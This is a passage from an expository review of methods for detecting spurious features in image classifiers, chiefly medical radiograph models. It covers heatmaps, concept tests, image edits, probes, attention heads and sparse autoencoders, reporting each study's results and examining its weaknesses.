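SpRAy also compares where the attribution falls, which suits a tag or a border that is always in the same place. It might not group images that share a token technicians can place anywhere on the patient, or a blur, which can leave the heatmap without a clear pattern. Delzer and Bender show that SpRAy works well on images of the digit 0, half of them coloured red. The heatmaps form two clusters, one for the model's use of colour and one for its use of shape, but the even split makes this about as easy as clustering gets. None of these demonstrations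 measured how often SpRAy produces a suspicious group for a model that doesn't rely on the feature.

### Wolves in snow

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains a prediction by dividing an image into patches, hiding different combinations of them and fitting a simple linear model to the changes in the output. The explanation consists of the patches with the largest weights. To test whether these explanations help people, the researchers trained a deliberately bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 images they had picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

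Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, and the two errors were a husky on snow classified as a wolf and a wolf without snow classified as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same images with explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

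| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the explanations may not have caused all of it. The same students answered twice and there was no control group, so some might have noticed the snow by looking at the pictures again. Almost half had named snow before they saw any explanation, helped by two classifier mistakes that strongly suggested it. The classifier also relied on snow almost completely, which is unlikely in a network trained on thousands of varied images.

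LIME could also miss snow. *LIMEtree* (2020) points out that LIME commonly hides a patch by filling it with its average colour, and a patch of snow filled this way still looks like snow. A model that relied on snow might then barely change its output, so LIME would give the patch a low weight. In the 2016 study, however, the explanation did highlight the snow.

Another experiment in the *Why Should I Trust You?* paper comes closer to testing whether explanations can reveal an unsuspected feature. Two classifiers sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. One had learned from the raw posts, including headers and authors' names, and the other from posts from which the researchers had removed many such words. The first was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on websites about the same subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). People recruited online, who were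 not machine-learning experts, saw explanations of both classifiers and chose the one they thought would work better in the real world. Most chose correctly. They did better when an algorithm selected a varied set of explanations than when the examples were random, so their success again depended on which explanations they saw.

But these participants had an easier job than the engineer. They only had to decide which of two classifiers was more sensible. An author's name in a list of important words is also easy to recognise as irrelevant to religion, whereas a bright patch in the corner of a radiograph is harder to interpret.

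### Heatmaps for planted features

Adebayo and colleagues tried to reconcile such successes with other studies in which people struggled to find spurious features. They added a tag, stripes or a blurred background to radiographs of hands and knees and to photographs of ten dog breeds. The hand collection had 12,282 training images and the knee collection had 5,778. The researchers trained five models for each condition, used the spurious score to tell reliant models from normal ones, and compared heatmaps in three ways.

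| Measure | What it compares | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | A reliant model's heatmap of an image with the feature, and the correct heatmap | High similarity |
| Cause for concern | A reliant and a normal model's heatmaps of an image without the feature | Low similarity |
| False alarm | A reliant and a normal model's heatmaps of an image with the feature | Low similarity |

The known-signal measure applies when an engineer already suspects the tag, and the cause-for-concern measure applies when the engineer has only untagged images. In a variant of the false-alarm measure, the researchers compared the normal model's heatmap with one that highlights only the spurious feature, which would be the correct heatmap for a model that relies on that feature.

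They measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images region by region and equals 1 if they are identical. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the tag in the bone age task:

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
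|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal (reliant model against the correct heatmap) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model against that same heatmap | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| False alarm (normal against reliant, with tag) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Cause for concern (normal against reliant, no tag) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All four methods seem to find the tag when a model relies on it (top row), but their scores are not much lower when it does not (second row). For the plain gradient, the heatmap scores 0.65 if the model relies on the tag and 0.56 if it does not. An engineer with a single model sees only one of these heatmaps, so she would struggle to tell which kind of model produced it. Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation separate the two kinds better, with a gap of about 0.2.

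The methods did no better on the other tasks. On the knee task, SmoothGrad scored 0.49 for reliant models and 0.48 for normal ones. On the dog task, the plain gradient matched the tag more closely in normal models (0.76) than in reliant ones (0.71). A method may highlight a tag because of its sharp edges and strong contrast, even if the model's decision does not depend on it. The normal models may also have responded slightly to the tag.

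Three of the four scores in the last row are below 0.4, which by Adebayo and colleagues' own rule of thumb means that reliant and normal models produced rather different heatmaps of untagged images. This makes the row harder to interpret than they suggest when they conclude that these methods do not signal a problem if the user does not know the feature. However, two normal models that started training from different random weights might differ just as much, and the paper does not include that comparison. Their conclusion still holds in practice because the engineer in the hospital has no normal model to compare with, so a difference between the heatmaps does not help her unless one of them looks wrong by itself.

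The methods did badly on the blurred background, even by the known-signal measure. Similarity to the correct heatmap ranged from 0.13 to 0.21 in the bone age task, and no method exceeded 0.35 in any task. If a model relies on the blur, its heatmap should highlight the entire background, but the heatmaps from these methods rarely do. However, a table in the paper's appendix gives much higher figures for blur in the bone age task, from 0.49 to 0.92, under a label that the paper does not define. The equivalent figures for the tag roughly agree with the main results. The blur result is therefore less certain than the rest, although the paper's text consistently describes blur as the feature that the methods failed to find.

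### Concepts and training examples

Concept activation (TCAV) raised fewer false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues used it to test how strongly each bone age class depended on the planted features and on six parts of the hand that radiologists examine, such as the wrist and the finger joints. In models that relied on a planted feature, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. In normal models, it did not indicate reliance on the planted features.

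When the researchers left out the planted features and compared only the scores for parts of the hand, a statistical test found no significant difference between models that relied on those features and normal ones. This does not prove that the scores were the same, but it gives an engineer nothing to act on, so she would still have to think of testing for the tag.

ACE, an automatic concept discovery method, cuts images into segments, groups similar segments and tests each group as a concept, so nobody has to name the tag in advance. But when Adebayo and colleagues tested the cutting step on their planted features, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

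Ranking training images by influence had a more misleading weakness. When the test image had the planted feature and the model relied on it, more of the top-ranked training images had the feature too, even when it was the blur. But researchers often judge such rankings by how many of the top images belong to the same class as the test image, assuming that a sound model learns about a class from its members. Because the tag appeared in only one class, this share was higher for models that relied on it, which made their explanations look better than a sound model's.

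### Two hundred people judge the models

Measures of similarity may not predict what people notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group that the models might rely on spurious features and did not warn the other. Each participant saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, as a control, only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

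| | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Reliant model, not warned | Reliant model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

A useful explanation should lower the reliant model's rating without changing the normal model's. Participants who were warned and given TCAV were the only group whose median rating for the reliant model was below the midpoint, and the researchers conclude that only this group rejected it. A warning without an explanation did not help, as those participants gave the reliant model a 4 and the normal model a 3.

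SmoothGrad and TCAV made participants who had no warning more doubtful about the reliant model. With either method, they gave it a median rating of 3 and the normal model a 4, while those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The paper marks the lower ratings as statistically significant. But 3 is a neutral answer, and a hospital that received it might well use the model anyway. Influential images lowered the ratings of both models to 3, which suggests that they made participants doubt models in general rather than detect the reliant one.

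Among participants who used TCAV, ratings of the two models differed by one point, with or without a warning. The warning lowered both ratings, moving the reliant model from neutral to a rejection and making people less willing to recommend the normal model. A team that warns its reviewers will have to accept that they reject some sound models too.

The wolf study looks less surprising next to these results. Its participants, all students who had studied machine learning, had seen two telling mistakes. The researchers had also asked them directly how the classifier distinguished the animals, which was a hint to look for a feature.

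### Do the explanations contain information that people cannot see?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the similarity measures are at fault. To show this, they invented heatmaps of known quality for a toy task in which a network separates hearts from ovals and the planted feature is a stripe. On the known-signal measure, an ideal heatmap scored 1.000 and a heatmap of random noise scored 0.965. On each of the other two measures, the scores of these two heatmaps differed by less than 0.01.

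This doesn't fit the earlier paper, in which Adebayo and colleagues estimated the similarity of two random images at less than 0.00023. A possible reason is the scale of the heatmaps. For two regions with the same average brightness, SSIM reduces to

SSIM = (2σ_xy + c) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + c)

Here σ_x² and σ_y² measure how much each region varies, σ_xy measures how much they vary together, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero, usually 0.0009 for pixel values between 0 and 1. If the regions are unrelated, σ_xy is 0. With a variance of 0.01 in each region, the score is then 0.0009 / 0.0209, or 0.04. With a variance of 0.00001, it is 0.0009 / 0.00092, or 0.98. SSIM can therefore give two faint heatmaps a nearly perfect score even when they are unrelated. The 0.965 shows that a score of 0.65 is hard to interpret without knowing what a random heatmap would score on the same scale,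 though it does not mean that the bone age results are noise.

Cardozo and colleagues propose to measure instead how well a second classifier can tell from an explanation whether it came from a reliant or a normal model. Their Explainer Divergence Score is that classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of explanations from both kinds of model, the lowest error that a classifier can reach, measured in bits, is

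lowest loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. If reliant and normal models produce the same explanations, D is 0 and the classifier can only guess. If their explanations never overlap, D is 1 and it need never be wrong. Real classifiers rarely came close enough to this limit to estimate D, so the researchers report accuracy. Because accuracy has the same meaning for every kind of explanation, it also lets them compare heatmaps with influential examples, which the earlier measures could not do.

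For each planted feature, the researchers trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 normal models. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30. The models sorted images by shape in two artificial datasets, dSprites (flat shapes) and 3dshapes (shapes in a three-dimensional scene). The heatmaps came from integrated gradients, and the concept scores came from a method that extracts concepts from a network's activations.

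| Collection and planted feature | Heatmaps | Influential examples | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

All the scores are above 0.5 by more than the margin of error, which is at most 0.04. Influential examples did better than heatmaps on dSprites but much worse on 3dshapes, so neither is better in general. On dSprites, noise spread over the whole image was harder to detect from heatmaps than a square or a stripe, similar to the trouble other methods had with blur. On 3dshapes, there was almost no difference.

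The most surprising scores are for images that neither contained the feature nor belonged to the class tied to it. On 3dshapes, the classifier still always correctly identified whether the model relied on the square from a heatmap of such an image. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in these heatmaps that would let a person do the same. They conclude that explanations often contain plenty of information about spurious features in a form that people cannot perceive.

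However, the classifier had learned from 140 models, each labelled as reliant or normal, and all the reliant ones relied on the same planted feature as those in the test. The hospital's engineer has one model and no labels. To build a similar training set, she would have to plant the tag in training data and train a hundred models on it. She would do that only if she already suspected the tag, and then she could test for it directly. To test whether the classifier can detect a feature nobody suspects, researchers could train it on models that rely on a square and test it on models that rely on a stripe.

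The classifier may also have detected something other than reliance. Only the reliant models had trained on edited images, which could have changed their heatmaps regardless of whether they used the square. The classifier's perfect accuracy on images from unrelated classes makes this more plausible. A fairer control would be models trained on images with the square in every class, because they would have seen it but had no reason to use it.

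The two papers are therefore compatible. Adebayo and colleagues showed that explanations give little help to people who do not know the spurious feature. Cardozo and colleagues showed that a machine can get much more help from explanations when it already has information about the feature. Neither group found a feature that was new to the person and that the machine had no information about.

### When the test image does not contain the feature

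A heatmap cannot highlight a feature that the image lacks, even when the feature's absence caused the mistake. If a network that relies on a tag to detect arthritis misses a case because the image has no tag, the heatmap may highlight parts of the knee joint and look sensible.

The feature is still present in the training images, where the network learned it. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, therefore draw the heatmap over a training image instead. Influence ranking already finds the training images that matter most for a prediction, and their method also shows which part of each image mattered.

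It starts with a score for how a training image affects a test image. L is the network's error on an image, and its gradient with respect to the weights θ gives the direction in which to change the weights to alter that error. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

S(train, test) = cos( ∇_θ L(train), ∇_θ L(test) )

If the gradients point the same way, the score is 1, and a further training step on the training image would also reduce the error on the test image. If they point in opposite directions, the score is −1 and the step would make the test error worse. For gradients of (3, 4) and (4, 3), the score is 24/25, or 0.96. The method then asks how S would change if each pixel of the training image changed slightly:

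heatmap = ∂S(train, test) / ∂(pixels of the training image)

SmoothGrad makes a saliency map less speckled by averaging over about 50 noisy copies of the image. Bacha and George also tried influence functions, the basis of Koh and Liang's ranking, but these tended to return unusual images that were hard to relate to the test image.

To check that the highlighted pixels matter, they ran an experiment on 1,000 pairs of training and test images from CIFAR-10. For each pair, they kept only the most influential pixels of the training image, replaced the rest with an average value, trained the network on the result for one step and measured the error on the test image. The test error fell by 0.078 on average when they kept the top 20% of pixels, but rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. The advantage over random pixels was no longer statistically significant when they kept 70%, as expected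 when the two selections largely overlap.

In the test on a spurious feature, a network learned to distinguish sheep from cows using training images that had a red square in the corner if they showed sheep. The test images had no square, and the network often mistook sheep for cows. For one such mistake, GradCAM highlighted mainly the sheep, so a user might have concluded that the network was using the right part of the image and had confused two similar animals. The most influential training images showed sheep with the red square, and the new heatmaps highlighted the square. This is plausible because the network would probably misclassify those sheep too without the square, so the square strongly affects how the network learns from them.

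A larger experiment on CIFAR-10 varied the share of dog images with a coloured patch from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the network more often misclassified ships with the patch as dogs, and more of the strongest attribution in the training images fell on the patch. But the test images were the ships with the patch, so an ordinary heatmap of them might also have highlighted it. The evidence that the method works on images without the feature therefore comes mostly from the sheep example. Each point in the larger experiment also rests on only five test images.

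Bacha and George did not test for false alarms either. To do so, they would have needed to train a network on images with the patch in every class, so that the network had no reason to rely on the patch. If the heatmaps still highlighted it, they would have the same weakness as the heatmaps that normal models produced for tagged hands.

The method also requires the training images, which a company that sells a network to a hospital may not share. The researchers recognised the red square at once because they had planted it. If the heatmap highlighted the background of a training radiograph, an engineer who had never thought of blur would still have to work out what was wrong with the background.

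## Do edited images and probes reveal what heatmaps miss?

An edit test measures a model's reliance on a feature directly, without a heatmap. The engineer changes only that feature in the image and measures how much the output changes. The test can therefore distinguish a tag that affects the output from one that is merely conspicuous.

Leaving the rest alone is the hard part, because the network may respond to the pasting itself. A control edit, such as the random patches in the COVID-19 study, estimates how much that contributes:

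effect of the feature = change after the real edit − change after a control edit

Suppose pasting a hospital tag onto images of healthy knees raises the average predicted probability of arthritis by 0.30, while pasting a blank rectangle of the same size raises it by 0.05. The tag itself then accounts for about 0.25.

An edit test can also fail because nobody thought to edit the feature that matters. An engineer who edits only the tag doesn't learn whether the network relies on the scanner. She may also wrongly conclude that the network ignores the tag, because erasing it won't change the output if the network can also recognise the hospital from an unusual border. Adding the tag to a radiograph from another hospital is a better test, because that image doesn't have the border.

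### Adding a disease to a radiograph

Unlike tags, diseases are not easy to cut and paste. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) edits them with a diffusion model, the kind of image generator that Delzer and Bender used for their portraits. The user supplies a radiograph and a short prompt, such as "right upper lobe mass". The tool adds noise to the radiograph and then removes it in steps, steering the image towards the prompt. More noise lets the model change more of the image. RoentMod needed no further training because its generator, RoentGen, was already trained to generate radiographs from text.

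A network may use signs of one disease as a shortcut for predicting another. Many chest-imaging networks predict several diseases at once, and very ill patients often have more than one, so a network could learn to treat any sign of illness as evidence for every disease it predicts. If an edit adds only a hernia to an image and the pneumonia score rises, the network has used the hernia as a shortcut.

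To check this, the researchers took 100 radiographs with no documented disease and used RoentMod to add each of eight findings separately, which made 800 edited images. A radiologist and a radiology resident read 400 each without knowing the prompts. They judged 745 of the 800 (93%) to be realistic. For six findings, the requested disease was visible in 89% to 99% of the images. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules, because they were visible in only 76% and 70% of their images, respectively.

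The readers also found diseases that nobody had requested. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images with added lung edema (fluid in the lungs), which makes medical sense because heart failure often causes edema. But it also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other prompts. The readers saw no unedited radiographs, so we can't tell how often they would have called a real image unrealistic or seen an enlarged heart in it. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of unedited images may have made the realism scores too optimistic.

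The researchers then tested four published networks. Two came from the TorchXRayVision library, one trained on four collections of radiographs and the other only on the NIH collection. The other two, ELIXR-B and Ark+, are foundation models, which are trained on large and varied data for use in many tasks. Because the networks' probabilities are not on the same scale, they converted each probability to a percentile among that network's predictions for the whole collection. A rise from the 20th to the 60th percentile counts as 40 points.

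In every network, adding one disease changed the scores for others. ELIXR-B's scores for pneumonia and edema typically rose by 58 to 75 points. Ark+ was the least affected overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for all the findings by 20 to 58 points. The NIH-only network was less affected than the one trained on all four collections.

Part of this may come from the edits. A higher score for an enlarged heart could be correct, since the edited images often showed one. Cooke and colleagues also compared each edited image with the untouched original. A better baseline would have been a copy that RoentMod had processed with a prompt for a normal chest, because the network might respond to invisible traces of the processing. Such traces could explain why both foundation models tended to report edema whichever disease the tool had added. They are unlikely to explain everything,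 because Ark+ responded much more to a mass than to the other findings, and a trace left by every edit would not produce a larger response to masses.

### Retraining on the edited images

The researchers then trained their own network on radiographs from 20,000 NIH patients and 136,000 synthetic images. To label the unrequested diseases that RoentMod adds, they used the readers' findings as probabilities. If the readers had seen edema in 46% of the images with an added enlarged heart, the label for edema in such an image was 0.46.

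The table compares this network with the NIH-only network from the library. It gives the change in AUC in hundredths, so +3 means a rise from 0.93 to 0.96.

| Disease | NIH | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | +3 | +5 | +7 | +2 |
| Lung edema | +19 | +8 | +5 | +3 |
| Fluid around the lungs | +5 | +6 | +3 | +1 |
| Pneumonia | +6 | +2 | +3 | +2 |
| Hernia | +11 | +21 | not tested | +11 |
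| Lung mass | +6 | −2 | +1 | −1 |

The gains are largest on the NIH collection, which supplied the real training images. Elsewhere they are mostly small, and detection of masses got slightly worse on two collections. MIMIC-CXR is not a fully independent test, because RoentGen was trained on it to generate radiographs. The largest single gain in the table, for hernias on MIMIC-CXR, is hard to interpret because the paper does not list hernia among that collection's labels.

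It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from removing shortcuts. Edema and hernia gained the most on the NIH collection, but they are also the two rarest diseases here, with 268 and 191 images out of 64,628. Synthetic images add many more examples of both, which could help even if the network had learned no shortcuts. Training on the same number of synthetic images without the matched pairs of healthy and diseased chests might separate the two explanations.

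When the researchers repeated the edit test, the retrained network responded much less to other diseases. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the network had trained on images from the same editing tool. The network also overcorrected. Each synthetic image had only one requested disease, so the network learned to lower its scores for the others when one was present. This new shortcut could cause it to miss a patient's second disease.

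### Comparing three models region by region

Some features are difficult to edit at all, such as whatever reveals a patient's sex in a brain scan. Achara and colleagues designed OSCAR, their method for comparing heatmap rankings, for such cases. For a network that detects a disease and may rely on the patient's sex, it works as follows:

1. Train two more models. One detects the disease but learns from data balanced by sex, and the other predicts sex.
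2. Compute a heatmap from each of the three models for every test image.
3. Divide the heatmaps into the same regions, such as squares of a grid, and rank the regions in each heatmap by their average attribution. The median rank of each region over all the images gives one overall ranking per model.
4. Measure how well the ranking of the model under test agrees with that of the sex model, beyond what both have in common with the balanced model.

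The last step matters because all three models may favour the middle of the image for ordinary reasons. The partial correlation removes this shared preference:

partial correlation = (r_TS − r_TB × r_SB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²))

Here r is the correlation between two rankings, T is the model under test, S is the sex model and B is the balanced model. Suppose T and S each have a correlation of 0.5 with B. If the correlation between T and S is 0.25, their partial correlation is 0, because B accounts for all the agreement. If the correlation between T and S is 0.8, their partial correlation is 0.55 / 0.75, or 0.73, and both rank certain regions higher than B does.

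The researchers applied OSCAR to gender and hair colour in CelebA portraits, sex and fluid around the lungs in CheXpert radiographs, and sex and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. They heavily biased the training data for the model under test. In the portraits, for instance, only 50 of 10,000 training images showed a blond man or a non-blond woman.

The partial correlations were between 0.85 and 0.97 for the portraits, between 0.76 and 0.92 for the radiographs, and 0.89 for the brain scans. The researchers then increased the share of images that went against the bias to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Worst-group accuracy rose, and the partial correlation fell to around zero for the radiographs and below zero for the portraits. This fall is better evidence than any single high correlation, because it happened as sex or gender became less useful for predicting the label.

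The p-values are less reliable. OSCAR computes them by shuffling the regions 10,000 times, which treats the regions as interchangeable. But the heatmaps came from GradCAM, and ResNet50's last layer has only 49 positions for an image of this size. A grid of 196 squares has four squares for each position, so neighbouring squares receive similar scores. Two smooth heatmaps can therefore agree by chance more often than the shuffled versions do.

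OSCAR also shows which regions contribute most to the partial correlation. In the portraits, this was mainly the lower part of the face. In the radiographs, the regions were spread widely, which Achara and colleagues suggest could reflect shadows from breast tissue. To test whether the regions mattered, they reduced their weight just before the network's final step and increased the weight of regions associated with the task. For ResNet50 on the portraits, worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, while with shuffled maps it averaged 21.1%. On the radiographs, it rose only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and for a second network, InceptionV3, it fell from 34.6% to 33.4%. The test therefore gives much stronger evidence that the located regions mattered in the portraits than in the radiographs.

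OSCAR can detect reliance on a feature that people cannot see, but only if someone already suspects that feature. An engineer who had never thought of scanners, for example, would have no scanner model to compare with. The sex model also needs a label for every patient's sex, and the balanced model needs enough patients in every group. The images must be aligned so that each region covers the same part of the body in every image.

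### Removing one patch at a time

In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) remove each part of an image in turn, so they don't have to choose which feature to test. A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that it processes together with the others. A typical one divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 tokens. Because the network accepts any number of tokens, a researcher can delete one instead of covering its pixels with a grey or blurred patch, as many other methods do. This reduces the risk that the network responds to the patch itself.

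The influence of token k is the resulting drop in confidence in the correct class:

Δ_k = confidence with all tokens − confidence without token k

The method then compares the influence of tokens inside a box drawn around the object with that of tokens outside it. One index divides the average influence outside the box by the average inside, and the other uses the largest influence instead of the average. A value above 1 suggests that the network relies more on the surroundings than on the object.

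The two indices can disagree. Suppose a box contains 96 tokens with an average influence of 0.002 and a maximum of 0.01. Of the 100 tokens outside, one covers a watermark and has an influence of 0.05, while the rest have none. The average outside is 0.0005, so the first index is 0.0005 / 0.002, or 0.25, which looks harmless. The second is 0.05 / 0.01, or 5, which reveals the watermark's influence.

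On ImageNet, Kang and colleagues found that how much networks of the same design relied on the surroundings varied substantially with their training. In some classes, several networks relied heavily on the surroundings for many images, often because of watermarks or backgrounds. The researchers also applied the method to breast masses.

As with the bird parts in FunnyBirds, removing one token at a time can miss evidence that appears more than once in the image, such as a watermark that spans four tokens. Blur and scanner noise also remain in the other 195 tokens. The box causes errors too, because it can contain a chest drain and exclude useful context. The method examines only images that the network classifies correctly, so it leaves out cases where a spurious feature has already caused a mistake.

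### Encoded or used?

All these methods work from the image, whereas probes read the network's internal activations and can detect features that no heatmap shows clearly. But, like the first step of TCAV, a successful probe proves only that the activations encode a feature, not that the network uses it. For example, a model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*).

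A feature may not affect a network's score even if the network uses every activation that carries it. Suppose adding a hospital tag raises one activation by 0.6 and another by 0.8, and the last step multiplies the first by 4 and the second by −3. The effects, 2.4 and −2.4, cancel, so the score stays the same. If the second weight were 3, adding the tag would raise the score by 4.8. A probe would detect the tag equally well in both cases because it uses only the activations, not the weights.

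Achara and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. They trained probes to predict sex or gender from the last layer of the heavily biased models and of the balanced ones:

| Data and network | Probe AUC, biased model | Probe AUC, balanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Portraits, ResNet50 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| Portraits, InceptionV3 | 0.944 | 0.942 |
| Radiographs, ResNet50 | 0.924 | 0.909 |
| Radiographs, InceptionV3 | 0.877 | 0.758 |
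| Brain scans, ResNet50 | 0.793 | 0.756 |

In most rows, the probe did almost as well on the balanced model as on the biased one, although the balanced model had a higher worst-group accuracy and so appeared to rely less on the attribute. Only InceptionV3 on the radiographs shows a large difference. An engineer who used probes to look for reliance would have flagged both models. The probes in the MedCLIP study have the same limitation for chest drains.

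Researchers can test whether a network uses a feature it encodes by removing the feature from the activations, or removing the component that carries it, and checking whether the output changes. If the output changes mainly for images with the feature, that is good evidence that the network uses it. If the output doesn't change, the network may not use the feature, it may have a second copy elsewhere, or the researchers may have removed the wrong thing.

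When Achara and colleagues removed the direction that encodes the sensitive attribute from the biased classifiers, performance did not change, although worst-group accuracy suggested that these classifiers relied on the attribute. An experiment by Fel and colleagues suggests one explanation, which is that the direction that best detects a feature can differ from the one along which activations move when the feature changes. They estimated the direction for the background in Waterbirds images both as the average difference between activations for the same birds on water and on land, and as the direction a probe had learned. Training a classifier to ignore the first gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, against about 80% for the second.

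A probe's failure to detect a feature is also inconclusive. In another experiment on these images, Fel and colleagues altered one layer so that a linear probe could barely detect the background (AUC 0.59). A more flexible probe still detected it with an AUC above 0.98, and linear probes could detect it again two layers later.

### An attention head that responds to corner text

In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for the component that processes text in the corners of radiographs. Attention heads move information between tokens in a transformer. Each head assigns the tokens weights that add up to 1 and determine how much information it takes from each token. They studied a 144-head network trained on everyday photographs.

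On a radiograph with text in the top left corner, one head put 34.6% of its attention on a single patch there, while an even spread would give each patch 0.5%. No other head exceeded 12.4%. The researchers then ran 200 radiographs from a COVID-19 collection through the network and flagged the 123 (62%) where the head's attention to the top left corner was more than twice its attention to the centre.

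The averages are less dramatic than the first example. In the flagged images, the head gave each of the nine corner patches 1.64% of its attention on average, or about 15% in total, compared with 4.6% if its attention were spread evenly. The researchers sorted the images by where the head's attention fell, not by whether the corner contained text, so the 62% doesn't measure how often the head responded to text.

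They tested what attracts the head by editing the corner. Covering it with flat grey changed more than intended, because the grey patch attracted even more attention. They then filled the corner with texture from its surroundings, and attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the centre rose by a factor of 1.52 in the flagged images and stayed about the same (0.99) in the others. Some of that difference follows from how the images were sorted. The weights must add up to 1, so attention that leaves the corner has to go elsewhere, and the unflagged images had little corner attention to lose.

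These edits show that the head responds to the contents of the corner. To test whether a diagnosis depends on the head, the researchers removed it from a network of the same design that others had trained to recognise chest diseases. The predicted disease changed in 4.9% of the flagged images and 5.2% of the others. Removing two more heads raised the figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. Neither difference between the flagged images and the others was significant. In a second network, removing the head changed only 0.5% of all predictions.

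Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the networks store the corner text in so many places that removing three heads leaves enough copies intact. But their results are equally consistent with the networks not using the text. They think the edits rule this out, but they measured the edits' effect on attention, not on the diagnosis. The two additional heads are also weak evidence, because the researchers chose them for concentrating on few patches and did not show that they respond to text.

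The researchers could help decide between the explanations by filling in the corner and checking whether the predicted disease changes. If it changed more often than after a control edit elsewhere, that would mean the network relies on the corner, and the failure to find the responsible heads would point to duplicate copies. If the prediction did not change, there would be no sign of reliance to explain.

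The researchers also found similar heads in two other vision transformers and the same behaviour on images from the NIH collection. After they trained all the layers on 200 radiographs, 121 of the 123 flagged images were still flagged. They argue that such training may reinforce a shortcut. But the head already behaved this way in a network trained on photographs, before it could have learned any link between hospital text and disease. It looks more like a general detector of high-contrast detail, which a medical network may or may not use.

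### Sparse autoencoders and a language model as judge

Unlike a probe, which tests one named feature, a sparse autoencoder produces a long list of unnamed candidates. It is a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a large set of learned features, using only a few at a time. This limit encourages each feature to stand for one recognisable thing. A person or another model then describes what the images that activate a feature have in common.

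Fel and colleagues applied this to chest drains in CheXpert. They used RAD-DINO, a network that turns a radiograph into 768 numbers per token, and trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features, up to 64 active at once. They kept the 120 features that best separated training images with a pneumothorax from those without. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then described each feature and scored it from 0 to 10.

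The researchers used two sets of instructions to have the language model score each feature. In one, they asked whether the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line, and 24 features scored at least 8. In the other, they asked more broadly whether it marked a cue that was not itself evidence of a pneumothorax, and 38 features scored at least 8, including ones for drains, heart-monitor leads, text printed on the image and the image border. The language model had no drain labels, so the broad version comes closer than most methods here to finding a feature that nobody has named, although its instructions gave a hint by mentioning medical equipment.

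The researchers checked these results directly by using drain labels to compute the direction in RAD-DINO's activations that separates images with and without a drain. They also built a set of eight directions from the features that the language model had flagged, and measured how fully these contained the drain direction. The score was 0.98 for both sets of instructions, where 1 means complete containment, so the flagged features captured the drain almost completely. Eight random directions among 768 would score only about 0.1.

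This shows that RAD-DINO encodes drains and that a language model can pick them out, but not that a particular classifier uses them. The same flagged features would come up for any classifier built on RAD-DINO with these training images. The evidence that a classifier can use drains comes from one trained on 1,152 radiographs in which every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and no other patient did. Its worst-group accuracy was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for one trained on balanced data. When the researchers trained it to ignore the flagged directions, it matched or exceeded the balanced classifier in several versions of the experiment.

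But the balanced classifier is easy to match, since guessing between two answers is right 50% of the time. Each group in the test set had only 25 patients, so 56% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 37% and 73%. The procedure also needed drain labels after all, so a hospital could not follow it without already suspecting drains. The researchers used the labels to choose the settings that worked best on 100 validation patients, and the 600 images from which they computed the directions contained equal numbers with and without a drain.

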